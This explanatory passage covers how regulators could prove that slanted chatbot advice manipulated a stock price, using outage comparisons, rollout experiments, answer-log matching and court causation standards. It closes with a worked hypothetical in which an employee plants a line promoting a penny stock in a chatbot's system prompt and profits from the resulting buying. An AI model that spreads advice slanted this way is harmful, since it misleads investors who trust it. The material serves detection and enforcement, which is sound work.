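With only one stock to study, it's often easier to detect an effect on the number of buyers than on the price. Suppose 600 small purchases of a stock normally arrive in two hours, give or take 50, and 150 of them result from a chatbot's advice. If the chatbot goes down for two hours, the count should fall to about 450, a drop of three times the usual variation. The effect on the price would be too small to distinguish from its normal movements.

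If the AI had an outage during the suspected period, investigators don't need the operator's help to check whether trading fell. This test relies on the same assumptions as the outage studies, chiefly that few users switch to another chatbot, and it works badly for software that doesn't query the AI while trading. *AIDA* (2026), a registry of AI outages, compared crypto trading bots' activity during outages with their activity on nearby days and on the same weekday in other weeks. Bots that exploit price gaps, and "sandwich" bots that buy just before someone else's purchase and sell just after, traded at close to their normal rates. The nearby-day comparisons rule out a fall of more than about a tenth. So even if automated buying continues through an outage, AI may still have helped to write or instruct the software.

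An operator may release a new model to some users before others. Suppose 100,000 users get it in the first week and 60 of them buy the pump company's shares, compared with 10 of another 100,000 who still have the old model. Chance would hardly ever produce a gap that wide if the two groups were alike. That is doubtful if paying subscribers got the new model first, because they may trade more. Both groups also trade at the same market price, so the comparison can show that the new model caused purchases but can't measure how those purchases affected the price.

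Countries where the service is unavailable allow a similar comparison. *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, compares Italian financial analysts with foreign analysts covering the same companies during Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT. The Italians used less AI and issued fewer earnings forecasts. Since the companies were the same, company news should have affected both groups equally. A regulator could compare purchases of a stock by investors in two countries, only one of which has the service, if it had reason to believe that they would otherwise have bought at similar rates. Investors who used location-hiding software to get around the block would make the difference look smaller.

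The timing of answers and orders provides more direct evidence. If the chatbot names the pump company to a user at 10:02 and that user buys its shares at 10:09, the advice probably contributed to the purchase, particularly if hundreds of other users do the same. But a news alert at 10:00 could have prompted both the question and the purchase.

The strongest study design uses the randomness in the chatbot's answers. When many people ask for promising small manufacturers on the same morning, some get the pump company's name and others don't, largely by chance. The regulator can match answer logs to brokerage accounts and compare how many people in each group bought the stock. News, videos and earlier price rises should affect both groups equally, so they can't explain a large gap. The regulator should compare only people who asked the same thing, because a user who has already mentioned the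 pump company is more likely both to get its name and to buy its shares. The comparison also needs enough accurate matches, which are harder to get because people often use different email addresses for chatbots and brokers.

A regulator would still have to estimate the effect on the price. It can work out which sell orders the chatbot's users filled, but not how other investors would have traded if those users had not bought.

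### How courts treat causation

Private investors usually have to prove that a deception caused their loss, and a recent case shows how an event study can help. In May 2022, after agreeing to buy Twitter for $54.20 a share, Elon Musk tweeted that the deal was "temporarily on hold", and the shares fell sharply. Investors who had sold at the lower prices sued, and in March 2026 a jury found Musk liable. NERA's *Testifying on Securities Fraud in Twitter Acquisition* reports that the jury adopted daily figures for the effect on the share price from David Tabak, the investors' expert, who works at NERA.

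The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Post-Trial Motions* (2026) explains why that part of the verdict survived. Tabak had combined the price data with news stories and analysts' reports, which generally attributed the fall to Musk's statement that the deal was on hold. Musk blamed a report on fake Twitter accounts, published two days after the tweet, but Tabak had found no mention of it in the coverage. The court also accepted a two-day window, because some people react to news only on the next trading day. The tweet had to be "one substantial cause" of the fall, but not the only one.

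That standard would help investors who followed a slanted chatbot's advice, but they would struggle to find the same kind of evidence. Journalists and analysts explain why Twitter's shares moved, but a year may pass without anyone writing about the pump company.

The court overturned the verdict on a similar tweet posted four days later. Musk argued that the market had not reacted to it. The investors replied that the tweet had kept the price down, but Tabak had declined to offer an expert opinion on that theory. Similarly, a chatbot that makes the same recommendation every day may support the price after the first day without moving it, and a regulator or investor would need an expert to estimate what the price would have been without the advice.

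Buyers who sue must also prove that the deception caused them a loss. The Supreme Court held in *Dura Pharmaceuticals v. Broudo* (2005) that paying an inflated price is not in itself a loss, because the buyer might sell before the truth comes out. A chatbot user who bought the pump company's shares at $2.50 and sold them at $2.50 would have no claim. Someone who still held them when the price fell would have to show that it fell because the deception ended.

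According to a 2015 ruling quoted by Fisch and colleagues, courts also generally require an event study that meets the 95% confidence standard. Fisch and Gelbach (2021), in *Power and Statistical Significance in Securities Fraud Litigation*, object that this threshold comes from academic research and doesn't match the legal standards of proof. In most US civil cases, claimants only have to show that their claim is more likely than not to be true.

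Evidence that AI advice moved a price could meet the civil standard of proof but fail a 95% significance test. Suppose a stock with 4% volatility has an abnormal return of 6%, which is too small to pass the test. If the court had thought it equally likely that the advice raised the price by 6% or had no effect, this return would make the 6% effect three times as likely as no effect. The comparison favours the claimant because it ignores smaller effects and other causes.

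Event studies have also appeared in government cases. At the insider-trading trial of Matthew Panuwat, who worked for the drug company Medivation, the SEC's expert used one to link news of Medivation's takeover to a rise in the shares of a similar company, Incyte, according to Brattle's *Shadow Trading* (2025). At Andrew Left's trial, a former SEC economist told the jury that Left's tweets had a "statistically significant" effect on share prices, according to Varona's *Citron Founder's Tweets Impacted Stock Prices, LA Jury Told* (2026). Left called it inconceivable that he could have moved the shares of massive companies, according to Bloomberg's *Andrew Left Found Guilty in Case That Spooked Short Sellers*, but the jury convicted him on most counts. Unlike a tweet, which has one author and an exact time, a chatbot's advice is spread across thousands of private answers over several days.

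Under the CFTC's traditional test, the price must also be artificial. An event study can estimate what the price would have been without the advice. It can't show that the difference was artificial, because honest advice that attracted the same buyers would have raised the price by the same amount. The regulator also needs evidence that somebody slanted the AI's answers.

### When the price effect may not matter

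A regulator can sometimes win by proving that a statement was misleading, without an event study to measure its effect on the price. The New York Law Journal explains that the deception in the cases against Left and Gallagher concerned the speakers' own positions, intentions and independence. Left wrote that Citron was "watching ROKU from the side", but he had bet against the streaming company Roku that morning and closed the bet within hours.

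A person's trades can show what they planned. According to the Justice Department's *Activist Short Seller Convicted for $21M Stock Market Manipulation Scheme*, Left placed orders to trade against his recommendations before he published them. He also used cheap options that expired within five days, which would make little sense for someone who expected the price to take months to move.

If an employee secretly holds a stock, deliberately slants a chatbot's advice towards it and then sells, the SEC can bring a case under Rule 10b-5 without proving how much of the price rise the chatbot caused. EU and UK law also bans attempted manipulation that fails to move the price. The price effect is still useful evidence because it helps show that the deception mattered to investors and how much it harmed them.

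The link between the advice and the price move also matters when the regulator tries to recover the profits. In *Sripetch v. SEC*, decided in June 2026, the Supreme Court held that the SEC doesn't have to prove that investors lost money before a court orders someone to give up unlawful gains (Cadigan, Shah and Skey, 2026, *Supreme Court Rejects Investor Loss Requirement for SEC Disgorgement*). The gains must still come from the wrongdoing, but courts accept a reasonable estimate of them, so the SEC can be less precise than an economist would want.

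### A complete investigation

Suppose the pump company's shares rise from $2.00 to $2.50 in a week. This is how an unusually lucky investigation might go.

On Monday, surveillance software raises an alert because 460 private investors have bought the stock, compared with about 60 on a normal day. The alert gives the regulator a reason to investigate, but it is not enough to show manipulation, because company news or a popular video could also explain the increase.

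An analyst finds no announcement or rumour that would explain the surge. A forum thread praises the company, but it first appeared on Wednesday, two days after the surge began. Ordinary explanations now look less likely, though a tip in a private chat group could still have caused the surge.

On Wednesday a popular chatbot is down from 1 p.m. to 3 p.m. About 140 private investors buy the stock during those hours on the other days of the week, but only 25 do during the outage. This suggests that the chatbot is driving the purchases. A failure of a large broker's app at the same time could also explain the drop, so the analyst checks that other small stocks traded normally.

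On Thursday the regulator starts asking the chatbot to name promising small manufacturers. The chatbot names the pump company in 156 of 390 answers, while no similar company appears in more than 12, and rival chatbots hardly ever mention the pump company. The regulator saves the answers and asks the operator to preserve its records. The regulator can now show that the chatbot names the company unusually often, but not that anyone intended this. The operator might have changed the chatbot's sources for an innocent reason, or the chatbot might have found an accurate article that the other chatbots did not.

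The CAT shows that three customers together bought 100,000 shares over the previous month for $200,000 and sold them all on Thursday and Friday for $240,000. Their brokers identify one as an employee of the chatbot's operator and the other two as the employee's relatives. That justifies a formal investigation. The suspicion would be much weaker if the employee had no access to the chatbot's instructions, or if the family had been buying shares in small manufacturers for years.

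The regulator then writes to 300 of the buyers and asks where they heard of the company, without mentioning AI. Of the 180 who reply, 120 name the chatbot and 70 send copies of their chats. The regulator now has good evidence that the chatbot gave the advice and that some people acted on it. The people who replied may not be typical, and some may misremember, so the defence could still dispute how many purchases the chatbot caused.

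The SEC subpoenas the operator's version history, which shows that someone using the employee's login added a line about the pump company to the system prompt at 9:40 p.m. on the Sunday before the surge, and deleted it on Friday after the last sale. Together with the hidden shareholding, this is strong evidence of a deliberate scheme, so the regulator may not need to establish exactly how much of the price rise the AI's advice caused. The employee's best defences are that a colleague used the login, or that a manager approved the line as a test. Messages between the employee and the relatives could rule these out.

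Criminal prosecutors who join the case obtain a warrant for the chats. They can find brokerage accounts for about half of the users who asked the chatbot for small manufacturers that week. Of 20,000 who were given the company's name, 1,000 (5%) bought shares. Of 30,000 who asked much the same question but were not given the name, 30 (0.1%) bought shares. At that lower rate, only about 20 of the 1,000 would have bought anyway. This is very strong evidence that the chatbot caused the purchases, unless the matching was faulty or the two groups had asked different questions.

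The last step is to examine the price. The market was flat that week, so the abnormal return is close to 25%. A stock with 4% daily volatility typically moves about 9% in five days, so the rise is statistically significant even in a single case. If the matched users are typical, the advice led to about 1,960 of the 2,000 purchases. Those purchases were worth $980,000, or nearly five ordinary days' trading, and were very probably a substantial cause of the rise. But professional traders also bought $150,000 more of the stock than they sold, and nobody can say exactly how much of the 50-cent rise they caused. If they had been acting on genuine news that the analyst missed, the estimate of the chatbot's effect would have to be lower.

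The SEC can accuse the employee of fraud and seek the $40,000 profit, and prosecutors can consider charges. Their evidence is weakest on the exact effect on the price, which matters most for how much the employee has to repay and for any lawsuits by the buyers. The case depends far more on the line in the system prompt. Without it, the same trades, purchases and price rise could also have come from an employee who read the chatbot's logs and bought ahead of honest advice, and the regulator would have to prove a different offence.
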